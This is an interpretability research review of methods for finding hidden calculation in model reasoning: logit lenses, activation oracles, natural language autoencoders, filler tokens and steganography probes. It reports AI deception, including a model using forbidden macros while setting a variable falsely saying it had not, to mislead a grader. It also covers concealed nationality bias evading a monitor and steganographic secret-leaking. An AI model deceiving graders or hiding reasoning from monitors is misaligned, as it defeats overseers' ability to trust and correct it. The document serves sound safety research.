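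Another difficulty is that a lens outputs words from the model's own vocabulary. Suppose training has changed "watchers" to mean anyone who might read the trace. An activation that represents such a reader could then produce "watchers" in the lens, and the researcher would still have to work out what the word means. The researcher could use the lens to find places where "watchers" ranks highly but doesn't appear in the text. Those contexts might reveal what the word has come to mean.

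Also, a reader who recognises ROT-13 can decode it, so the activations give that reader no usable information beyond the text. The experiment is a good test of whether a lens can recover known content, but it can't show how often odd words have any content.

A direct test would use the same controls as a probe. A researcher could collect lens lists at odd words and at matched ordinary words, then ask a judge to match each list to the problem it came from. The concept vectors in the appendix could test particular guesses, such as whether "watchers" has come to mean "grader". If it has, a "grader" vector built from ordinary sentences should match the activations at "watchers" unusually well.

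### Models that answer questions about activations

A list of words can't easily express that a model has tried one method, found an error and gone back to another, so researchers have used language models to describe activations in sentences. The forerunner was Patchscopes, by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, which inserts an activation into a prompt and has the model put it into words. It needs no training, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning a model for the task works substantially better.

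Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned models to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle is usually a copy of the model under study. It receives the activations at placeholder tokens, alongside a question in ordinary English. Its training combines three kinds of task:

- answering questions about conversations where an instruction the oracle can't see determines the answer
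- yes-or-no classification
- predicting the text just before or after the place the activations came from, which needs no labels

Adding more kinds of training data consistently improved the oracles. In one example, a model had learned to give clues to the word "tree" without saying it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle identified both the secret word and the model's aim.

A researcher could ask an oracle what a model is calculating at "marinade", but a correct answer might not come from hidden content. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and answers from that text. Anyone reading the trace could do the same, so the oracle's answers at odd words need to be compared against the same surface baseline as a probe's.

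The wording of the question can also influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings raised or lowered their scores by as much as 10%. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. A question such as "What is the model hiding at this word?" would strongly encourage a made-up answer.

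*Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends giving the oracle activations from several layers and positions, and training it on text that the model under study wrote. Training on this text should help with odd words, because ordinary web text contains almost nothing like "they parted disclaim marinade".

### A blind spot for the hidden word

Training an oracle on the same model it will examine can backfire, even though one might expect an oracle trained on a model with a secret word to become especially good at finding that word. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) taught copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained a separate oracle on each player's activations and another on those of the original model.

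The opposite happened. The effect was clearest for players that had trained only on Taboo and gave helpful clues:

| Oracle's training | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with no secret word | 94% | 99% |
| Player with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Player with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

When Bersia and Gaintseva trained a player with two secret words, the "leaf" oracles gave "leaf" a low probability but "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracles did the reverse, so the oracles hadn't become worse at everything. For players that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

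Linear probes could still identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations far more often than the 20% expected by chance, so the information had reached the oracle even though its answers left it out. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 restored the most probability to the secret word, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed how those layers used the information.

Probes on the players' activations were nearly perfect, but activations from the same fine-tuned player appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could have learned to recognise the player instead of the secret word. Bersia and Gaintseva therefore applied a logit lens to the average difference between each player's activations and the original model's. The secret word ranked highly when cooperative players gave clues, but some results for the stricter players were no better than a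 baseline with shuffled labels.

The oracle may have this blind spot because the secret word was present throughout its training but rarely helped it answer a question, so it learned to ignore the word. If so, an oracle trained on o3's activations might also learn to ignore whatever "marinade" represents, because that would be constantly present in its training data. A second oracle, trained on a checkpoint from before RLVR, would be a sensible check. The study covers one small model and five words, so how often such blind spots occur elsewhere is unknown.

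### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic removed the question altogether. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only z and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

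L = E ‖ h − R(z) ‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. A description that captures more of the activation should lead to a smaller error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖ h − h̄ ‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, and the FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions still leave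 out a substantial part of each activation.

One safety test applied the method to a training transcript in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. The model used one anyway and added a variable falsely indicating that it hadn't. Nothing in its visible output explained why, but the autoencoder's descriptions referred to a grader that the variable would mislead. A similar description at the word "watchers" or "scoreboard" would be a good reason to investigate further.

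Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited some of these descriptions to check whether they reflect something the model uses. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number after a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the descriptions at the end of the reward rule, replaced "reward" with "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. But the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

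The autoencoder also picked up a model's unstated suspicions that it was being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each of many Opus 4.6 transcripts and counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

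On a test involving blackmail, the method's descriptions showed awareness of being tested less often than the visible text did. Even tokens right next to an explicit remark about testing had descriptions that omitted it. A researcher studying odd words would therefore have to read the descriptions at those exact words, and finding nothing at one token would be little evidence about the next.

The choice of layer also matters. In an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim, an AI agent using an autoencoder trained on a layer near the middle of the model could find the cause without any of the training data. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed specific quirks of the model, but not the idea that connected them.

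### Descriptions that are partly invented

Descriptions from natural language autoencoders often contain false claims about the text the model is reading. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

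A reader can use these checks on claims about the visible text, but not on a claim that the model is hiding a failed calculation, because there is no text to compare it with. The verbalizer may also infer more than the activation contains, as the Translator in the previous section might have done. Its initial training adds to this risk because it used plausible guesses about what a model might be thinking. At "marinade", a reader could easily mistake a plausible guess about the problem for a reading of the activation.

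A researcher also can't discard descriptions just because they sound wrong. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* considers a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description probably doesn't match the model's calculation, but no one can rule out that it does, so the post doesn't call it false. Conversely, a description at "marinade" that mentions cooking may be accurate about the word's usual meaning but reveal nothing about why the model wrote it in a chemistry problem.

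Patching between runs, as in the parcel example, is a better test of a specific claim, such as an intermediate result of 12. A claim is more credible if it repeats at neighbouring words, but that also suggests the odd word isn't special.

The compute required limits how widely researchers can use the method. The reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Each activation then needs a description of about 500 tokens, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Describing a few hundred odd words and their matched controls would be manageable.

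The descriptions can also become strange, for much the same reason as reasoning traces under RLVR, because the reward depends on how well the reconstructor recovers the activation and leaves the wording largely unconstrained. In early runs without the initial fine-tuning, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. In later runs, writing quality still declined steadily, despite a penalty for straying far from the starting model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning. They still think enough further training would probably produce a code that only the reconstructor could read.

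## Hidden calculation over dots and counting sequences

A row of dots is the extreme case of an odd word, because when the same dots follow every question, a reader can't learn anything from them about a particular answer. Such text is called filler tokens. If a model does better with filler than without it, it may be calculating at those positions, and researchers may be able to learn what it calculates from the activations there.

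### How the benefit appeared

In an early test, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* replaced a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning with dots on eight multiple-choice tasks. The dot sequences ranged from zero tokens to the length of the model's longest reasoning trace, in steps of five. Accuracy did not rise on any task and fell slightly on some, possibly because the model had rarely seen such text in training.

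*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a small model can learn to use dots to calculate. The four-layer model received a list of short digit strings and had to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, counting only the last digit of each sum. On lists of 12, it was 100% accurate with dots and 66% accurate without them, which is close to guessing. In principle, each dot can add one pair of strings in one layer and look for a matching third string in the next. The last position then only has to check whether any dot found a match.

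The model learned this only when its training data included both dots and examples that wrote out the sum of every pair, so that each step was independent of the others. When the written examples resembled human reasoning, in which one step depends on the last, eight of nine runs gained nothing from dots and the ninth seemed to make little use of them.

To check whether the dots helped the model answer, Pfau and colleagues froze the trained model except for its final attention layer, which they retrained to answer with fewer dots. With 60% of the dots, accuracy was 98%. The retrained layer might have learned the task by itself, so they repeated the test on an easier version that a model can solve without dots. On that version, 2% of the dots were enough for a perfect score, which suggests that the layer relied on the dots only when the task required them.

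In theory, the number of layers in a model limits how many dependent steps it can take over dots, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. Adding dots lets the model do more work in parallel but doesn't raise this limit. A word that the model chooses can get around the limit by passing a result back to the first layer, where the next step can begin. If a model writes "marinade" regardless of what it has just calculated, that word has the same limit as a dot, and a long chain of dependent steps would have to pass through other words.

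Other researchers have trained models to use special tokens, as in *Thinking Without Words* (2026), which replaces the readable trace with abstract tokens that have no meaning in human language. Larger models also began to benefit from filler without such training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked questions that require several facts in sequence, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Counting from 1 to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt marked any response that returned reasoning as wrong, but acknowledged a small chance that some reasoning went unreported. Claude Opus 4 also improved, from 17% to 31% on two-step questions.

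The prompt's description of the filler does not seem to explain the effect. In an online discussion of a similar experiment on mathematics problems, the experimenter relabelled the filler numbers as "distractor tokens". Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.1% with either description, compared with 45.2% without filler.

### Two open models on four tasks

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the activations behind this effect in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Neither had undergone reinforcement learning for written reasoning. Each prompt contained five solved examples, a question, some filler and the word "Answer:", with an instruction to give only the answer. There were four kinds of task:

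- adding a given number to a remembered fact, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93
- adding the atomic numbers of two elements
- giving one letter of a name that the model has to work out, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana
- solving a short chain of equations with nonsense variable names

| Task | Model | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
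| Two atomic numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Two atomic numbers | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Equations (easier version) | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

With counting filler, 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 answers on atomic numbers changed from wrong to right, but the overall gain was small, so many others must have changed from right to wrong.

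Dots, the alphabet and numbers in order raised accuracy about equally on the first task, while scrambled sequences raised it about 10 points less. Filler before the question did not help. This fits the idea that the model uses the extra positions to work out the answer, since it can't start before reading the question. But another large open model, Qwen 3 480B, improved only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

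### Where 77, 35 and 112 appear

Brauer and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the sum of the atomic numbers of iridium and bromine, 77 + 35 = 112. They applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position and recorded the highest-ranked number.

Across the questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots, the first number (here 77) appeared earliest. It was clearest at the label "Filler:" just before the dots, where it ranked first at layer 50 in 79% of cases. The second number (35) was clearest at one of the later dots, at layer 51, in 58% of cases. The total (112) appeared in the last layers just before the answer and was clearest at the answer position, in 88% of cases. The two addends are better evidence of hidden calculation than the total, because they appear nowhere in the text, whereas the model was about to write the total.

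When the model answered wrongly, both addends were usually still present but the correct total was missing. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model retrieved the facts but failed to add them. That seems right, although the missing total is weaker evidence than the presence of the addends. The last layers mostly contain the answer the model is about to give, so when that answer is wrong, the correct one will almost always be faint there.

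Brauer and colleagues compared dots with written reasoning on the equations. One problem sets bec to 50 and cad to twice bec minus 21, then asks for twice cad minus 29, so the intermediate values are 100, 79 and 158 and the answer is 129. Without filler, these values appeared in order from earlier to later layers, all at the answer position. With dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Calculation over dots therefore looks more like the model's usual single pass spread over more positions than like silent step-by-step reasoning. The comparison is visual and covers only one task, as they acknowledge.

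Attention patterns suggest that the information reaches the answer through the filler. In DeepSeek V3, attention from the answer position to the question peaked at 15.8%, at layer 40, when there was no filler. With filler, this fell to 3–4%, while attention to the filler reached 13% with 10 dots and 18% with 100. The filler positions attended to the question and to one another.

### Transplanting the filler

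Brauer and colleagues used a form of activation patching to test whether the answer depends on what the model stores at the dots. They took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. For example, one might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), and the other for the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (107). They ran the model on both, then replaced the keys and values at the filler positions of the first run with those from the second. They left everything else unchanged, including the question about Mozart.

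Across 500 pairs with 100 dots, the second question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the likely next tokens. The model switched to that answer in 13% of cases. The share was 22% when the model had originally answered the second question correctly and the first one wrongly. As in the parcel example, such a specific change means the filler carries information the model uses. The model could still read the original question directly, which may be why switches were uncommon.

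The result was similar for values that the model has to calculate. In 409 pairs of equation problems, the transplant moved the other problem's answer from rank 236 to rank 15. It changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, but the new answer matched the other problem's in only 6%. So the transplant mostly corrupted the answers it changed, rather than replacing them with the other problem's answer.

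Brauer and colleagues then tested more precisely whether the numbers matter at the positions where the lens shows them, using pairs of atomic-number sums that differed in only one element. With 50 dots, the filler region had 53 positions, including the label. They marked the positions where the lens showed the changed number in more than 15% of correct examples, then transplanted either the marked positions or all the others.

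| Number changed | Positions transplanted | Rise in rank of the other answer | Complete switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | 12 marked | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | 41 others | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | 16 marked | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | 37 others | 12 | 0.2% |

Twelve positions produced 93% of the full effect for the first number, while the other 41 had very little effect. This is good evidence that the lens found positions the model uses, since the unmarked positions serve as a control for the disruption that any transplant causes. It doesn't prove that the model uses the number itself there, because a transplant copies everything stored at a position, which could include the name of the element.

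### Recovering the numbers without labels

An auditor would not know which numbers to look for, so Brauer and colleagues also built a four-stage decoding procedure that needs no training and no correct answers.

First, they record the residual stream at every layer and filler position, which gives about 7,000 numbers at each. Second, they apply the logit lens to the later half of the layers and subtract each token's average probability across all questions at the same layer and position. This removes tokens that appear whatever the question, such as formatting words. Third, they add up what remains:

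score(w) = Σ_{ℓ,i} [ p(w | ℓ, i) − p̄(w | ℓ, i) ]

where p is the lens probability of token w at layer ℓ and position i for one question, and p̄ is its average over questions. To save space, they keep only the top 30 tokens from each layer and position. The 50 tokens with the highest totals go on to the last stage, in which a language model, either Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the list and guesses what the model was calculating. This judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

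One published list begins with the Chinese word for boron, then "Neptune", "filler" and "93", and soon afterwards includes "5" and "Np". Boron is element 5 and neptunium (Np) is element 93. The list also contains "Californ", and californium is element 98, which is the sum of 5 and 93.

The next table shows how often the hidden value was among the top two tokens of the relevant type, and how often it was among the judge's top two guesses. For atomic numbers, both addends had to be in the top two. All figures come from questions the model answered correctly.

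| Task | Model | Tokens alone | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Two atomic numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 51% | 82% |
| Two atomic numbers | Kimi K2 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

The best judge recovered the hidden values 82% to 94% of the time. Its success fell to about 1% when it received a list from a different question, so it wasn't just guessing common answers. The judges added almost nothing on the equations, whose nonsense variable names offer no context.

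Two further controls on the atomic-number task tested what Sonnet contributed. With only the numbers left in the list, its success fell to 36% for DeepSeek V3 and 73% for Kimi K2, about the same as with the tokens alone. When the researchers kept all the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it fell to 39% and 28%. Brauer and colleagues conclude that Sonnet chooses among numbers in the list and does not generate them. This seems only partly true, because Sonnet still named both correct numbers in 39% of DeepSeek V3 cases after they were removed, probably by converting the names of elements back into atomic numbers. Those names also came from the activations, so the information was there, but Sonnet did some of the decoding.

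The procedure also uses more prior knowledge than the word "unsupervised" might suggest. For sums, the judge is asked which two numbers the model was thinking about, but no one could write such a specific question about an odd word like "marinade".

### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested how widespread the effect is. They defined invisible reasoning as consequential calculation that leaves no interpretable trace in the output, and looked for three signs of it: performance improves with filler, the improvement depends on which filler the model receives, and different models benefit from different kinds.

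They gave 13 models multi-step arithmetic and four-digit multiplication, with ten solved examples and the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. These are some of the results:

| Model | Arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
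| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is probably misleading. That model wrote out its reasoning in roughly 90% of responses despite instructions not to. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those responses, which may have left mainly the easier problems. They kept Opus 4.5 from writing out its reasoning by starting its answer for it.

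The kind of filler affected accuracy, but sometimes for reasons other than hidden calculation. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication without filler and almost zero after a list of animals or fruits, because it abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length. A difference in accuracy between fillers is therefore weak evidence of hidden calculation unless the researcher also checks what the model writes.

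Baherwani and colleagues looked for a mechanism in Qwen3-235B. On a task that involves counting variables in code, a list of animals helped much more as filler than the Fibonacci numbers. Copying the activations from the animals into a run with Fibonacci numbers recovered 95% of the difference at layer 0. Activations that early contain little beyond the words themselves, so this is almost the same as putting the animals back. Copying at later layers was more informative. Recovery stayed high up to layer 30, fell to 40% at layer 60 and vanished by layer 70, probably because the useful information had already passed from the filler to later positions. They also trained probes to predict the answer from the average activation over the filler. At layer 75, probe accuracy was 70% for animals, compared with 55% for Fibonacci numbers and 56% without filler. No single position was enough for either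 the patch or the probe.

Filler can also raise accuracy without holding calculation about the question. On multiplication without solved examples, counting raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the researchers stopped the filler positions from reading anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The gain may instead come from a change in how the model spreads its attention or in the position of the answer. If deleting "marinade" lowered a model's accuracy, the same kind of effect could be responsible.

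Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler helps a model follow a second rule that its output doesn't explain. The system prompt instructed the model to write "N/A" whenever the product was odd. With filler, Opus 4.5 did so in 44.5% of the relevant cases, up from 33.5%, and its multiplication got no worse. Filler produced no significant gain on two harder rules. A product is odd exactly when both factors end in an odd digit, so the model could apply the rule without computing the product, although the researchers describe the check as requiring a property of an answer the model has not yet produced. The experiment shows that filler can help with a simple side task, but not that it can help a model pursue a hidden goal.

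### Training changes the words more than the benefit

The training experiments most closely resemble how odd words might develop. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B on multiplication while it wrote its own filler. They applied the learning signal only to the answer tokens, but the model still developed strong preferences in its filler. After about 30 steps, it mostly used colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet (alpha, bravo, charlie). When they tested a model after such training, the NATO alphabet lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points, although it had helped before training. In a separate check on 10,000 problems, random numbers gave no significant benefit either.

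This is a useful parallel for "marinade" because it shows that reinforcement learning can make a model favour particular words even when they carry no readable content and give little or no lasting benefit, as 1a3orn's by-product explanation would predict. A model's strong preference for a word is poor evidence that the word serves a purpose. Fine-tuning Qwen on filler written by Opus 4.5 did not transfer the benefit, presumably because the useful part was in the activations, not the words.

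The researchers then tried to make the model hide calculation in ordinary text. The model received two grade-school problems, wrote a trace for each, and earned reward for solving the second while keeping any sign of the second problem out of the first trace. It reached 96.5% accuracy on the second problem by writing an empty-sounding first trace. Deleting that trace lowered accuracy to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token restored the original accuracy. The model therefore needed only some token in that position, so the drop is not evidence that the trace hid content.

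The model learned a simple form of concealment when a different reward favored traces that misled an untrained copy of itself. It would state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", continue to a false conclusion, and then give the right answer anyway. A search for odd vocabulary would miss these cues because, like "scoreboard", they are ordinary words.

### From dots to "marinade"

*HybridThinker* trains a model to store content at tokens whose identity encodes nothing. DeepSeek V3 did much the same with dots, although it had not chosen them or been trained to use them, and nobody meant to hide anything. So if a probe recovered an intermediate result at "marinade", that alone would be weak evidence that the word had acquired a meaning, and even weaker evidence of concealment.

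A closer analogy to odd words is filler that the model writes itself. Brauer and colleagues tested this with Kimi K2.5, a successor to Kimi K2 that did have reinforcement learning for reasoning. They left its reasoning section empty, showed it examples with filler and told it not to explain its work. It wrote the filler correctly in 71% of 1,300 attempts. Among those, accuracy on the equations was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. Some of the gain could arise because the model followed the format more often on easier problems, but filler that the researchers supplied had a similar effect, raising accuracy from 31% to 46%.

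This experiment avoids the problem with the parcel example, because the hidden values are not simply copies of numbers in the prompt. In the equations, the intermediate value that the model had to calculate was among the top two decoded numbers 82% of the time, compared with 2% for the number given in the prompt. The experiment shows where the model keeps a result, but the activations add little for a capable reader, who could work out the value from the prompt in a few seconds.

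The decoding procedure would need changes to work on odd words. Subtracting the average removes anything that is the same at every occurrence, so if "marinade" always meant "this approach has failed", the subtraction would delete that meaning. o3's odd words also sit among ordinary sentences that may already contain the intermediate results, whereas Kimi and DeepSeek had no written reasoning around their dots. The lists would therefore need the same text and matched-word controls that a probe needs.

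Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose hidden values have names, such as a number or a city, but an intention to deceive might never appear as a single word. A model trained to evade detection might also spread its calculation out or make it resemble harmless activity, which their models had no reason to do. Their models couldn't reason openly, so the results don't show how much a model calculates silently when it is free to write its reasoning down.

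Some newer models may not need filler. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports an informal test in which the model had to find the capital farthest down the Danube, recall the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. GPT-6 Astra answered correctly in 70% of 50 attempts with no visible reasoning, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The post describes Astra as a looped model, which runs information through some of its layers more than once, and tentatively suggests that this design helps with hidden reasoning. If a model can do this much before writing its first word, researchers should also look for hidden results at the end of the prompt, before any odd word appears.

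## What probes find in models trained to hide content

A probe that finds nothing at "marinade" may have missed something, and outsiders can't check because they don't know what o3 was computing there. Researchers therefore test probes on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a behaviour, such as the ROT-13 model and the Taboo players. If a probing method can't find content that researchers planted, its failure to find any at an odd word is weak evidence that there is none. A method that finds the planted content might still miss a habit that developed without deliberate training.

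### What a planted secret can test

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a shortage of good examples is the main obstacle to research on detecting deception. To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The right label depends on why the model acted, which is often unclear from its behaviour. For example, an opossum playing dead and a poker player bluffing can both mislead others, but the opossum acts by reflex, while the player acts because of what the opponent will believe.

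Smith and colleagues discuss a case close to the problem of odd words. A model learned through reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model did this by reflex rather than by plan, but think it would take further investigation to tell. Either way, the critical words carried hidden content, so researchers can use such a model to test whether a probe detects hidden content, though perhaps not whether it detects an intention to deceive.

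Planted content may also be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent could work out what each model had learned by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning, even when the activations came from seemingly unrelated text. The paper describes these traces as artificially strong because they were far stronger than those of ordinary chat training.

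In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects how easily a quirk can be found. They trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each quirk appeared about equally often. Even so, the success of activation oracles, steering and the two lenses varied greatly between methods. Quirks built into one of the model's original training stages were often harder to find than quirks added afterwards.

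Models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's responses were generally much harder to read. If this also holds for larger models, a model that learned o3's vocabulary from o3's outputs would be a poor substitute for o3. RLVR differs from all seven methods, so a probe's success rate on model organisms is at best a rough guide to its success rate on drifted vocabulary.

### A secret carried by fluent text

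Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, fine-tuned models to leak a four-letter secret from the prompt through their choice of words. The scheme works because ordinary prose often allows more than one plausible word, such as "robust" or "sound". The responses read normally, but someone with the key can recover the 32-bit secret.

The detection experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. Westphal and colleagues trained some versions by updating all the weights and others with LoRA, which adds a small correction to the weights. They generated 1,000 responses of 32 tokens, each with a different secret, to simple requests unlike those in the training data. They recorded activations at four evenly spaced layers, trained probes on 800 responses and tested them on the other 200.

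The first kind of probe was a logistic regression for each position, which predicted the bit hidden there. An investigator can train it only after working out the code. The second was a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It combined the activations from all 32 positions to predict a vector representing the letters of the secret. An investigator can train this probe without knowing the code, but needs a set of known secrets.

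In most versions, the bit probes did about as well on the fine-tuned model as on the base model through the middle layers. At the final layer, they reached 95–100% accuracy on the fine-tuned model and about 60% on the base model, where chance is 50%. One variant of the hiding scheme was an exception, and the gap between the fine-tuned and base models was less clear for Ministral when all its weights had been updated. The second kind of probe also did better on the fine-tuned models, but by a smaller margin.

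The paper summarises these results as "up to 33% higher accuracy" without saying whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. A rise from 60% to 95% is 35 percentage points, or 58% in relative terms, so the 33% appears to be in percentage points. It doesn't exactly match the gaps reported for individual versions, however.

The near-perfect scores are not very surprising, because the final layer's activation determines the next word's probabilities. If that word carries a hidden bit, the activation will too. An investigator who knows the code may learn little more from the bit probe than from decoding the text.

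To separate detection from decoding, Westphal and colleagues scrambled the secret, which makes the text much harder to decode. They say this makes the secret impossible to recover from the output, but that seems too strong, since there are only 456,976 possible secrets and someone with the key could presumably try them all. The second kind of probe still did better than on the base model, except on Ministral with all its weights updated. The bit probes did better than on the base model in only three of eight comparisons.

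### The base model as a control

The prompt states the secret in plain text, so a probe that beats chance is not evidence that the model is hiding it. The probe scored 60% even on the base model, which nobody had trained to leak anything. Only the gap between the base model's score and the fine-tuned model's can be evidence that fine-tuning created a hidden channel.

The study compares the fine-tuned models only with the base model. Fine-tuning gave them much practice on prompts that contain secrets, and this alone might make a secret easier to recover from their activations. A better control would be a model fine-tuned for equally long on the same prompts but with ordinary responses. Nothing in that training would teach it to match a list of hidden bits, so the jump from 60% to 95% or more would probably remain. Some of the smaller gaps might disappear, such as the one for a scrambled version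 of Llama, where the second probe's cosine similarity was 0.42, compared with 0.34 for the base model.

To address the concern that narrow training makes hidden content too easy to find, Westphal and colleagues replaced a quarter of the training data with ordinary instructions and responses. Final-layer bit accuracy was still at least 96% in 15 of 16 versions, and the second probe scored higher than it had on the base model in all 16. This is reassuring, although three quarters of the data still taught the model to hide secrets.

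In a test of an odd word, the checkpoint from before RLVR serves as the base model, and a supervised model like Sullivan and Koller's could serve as the harmlessly fine-tuned model.

### Why unusual output is a poor signal

Traditional methods for detecting hidden messages compare suspicious text with clean text. For language models, this often means measuring the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two models' predictions, or perplexity, which is how improbable one model's text is under the other. But harmless fine-tuning also changes both measures. An earlier checkpoint would give o3's "marinade" a very low probability whether or not the word carried any content. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, by Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, adds that nobody has a sample of reasoning known to be clean to use as the reference.

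A model can also hide information with little change to its predictions. Suppose its most likely next word has a probability of 50%, a second word has 30%, and the rest share 20%. To write the second word under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, the model only has to raise that word to a tie. The smallest change gives both words the geometric mean of their probabilities and rescales everything to add up to one:

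r = √(0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.387

D_KL = ln( 1 / (2r + 0.2) ) ≈ 0.026 nats

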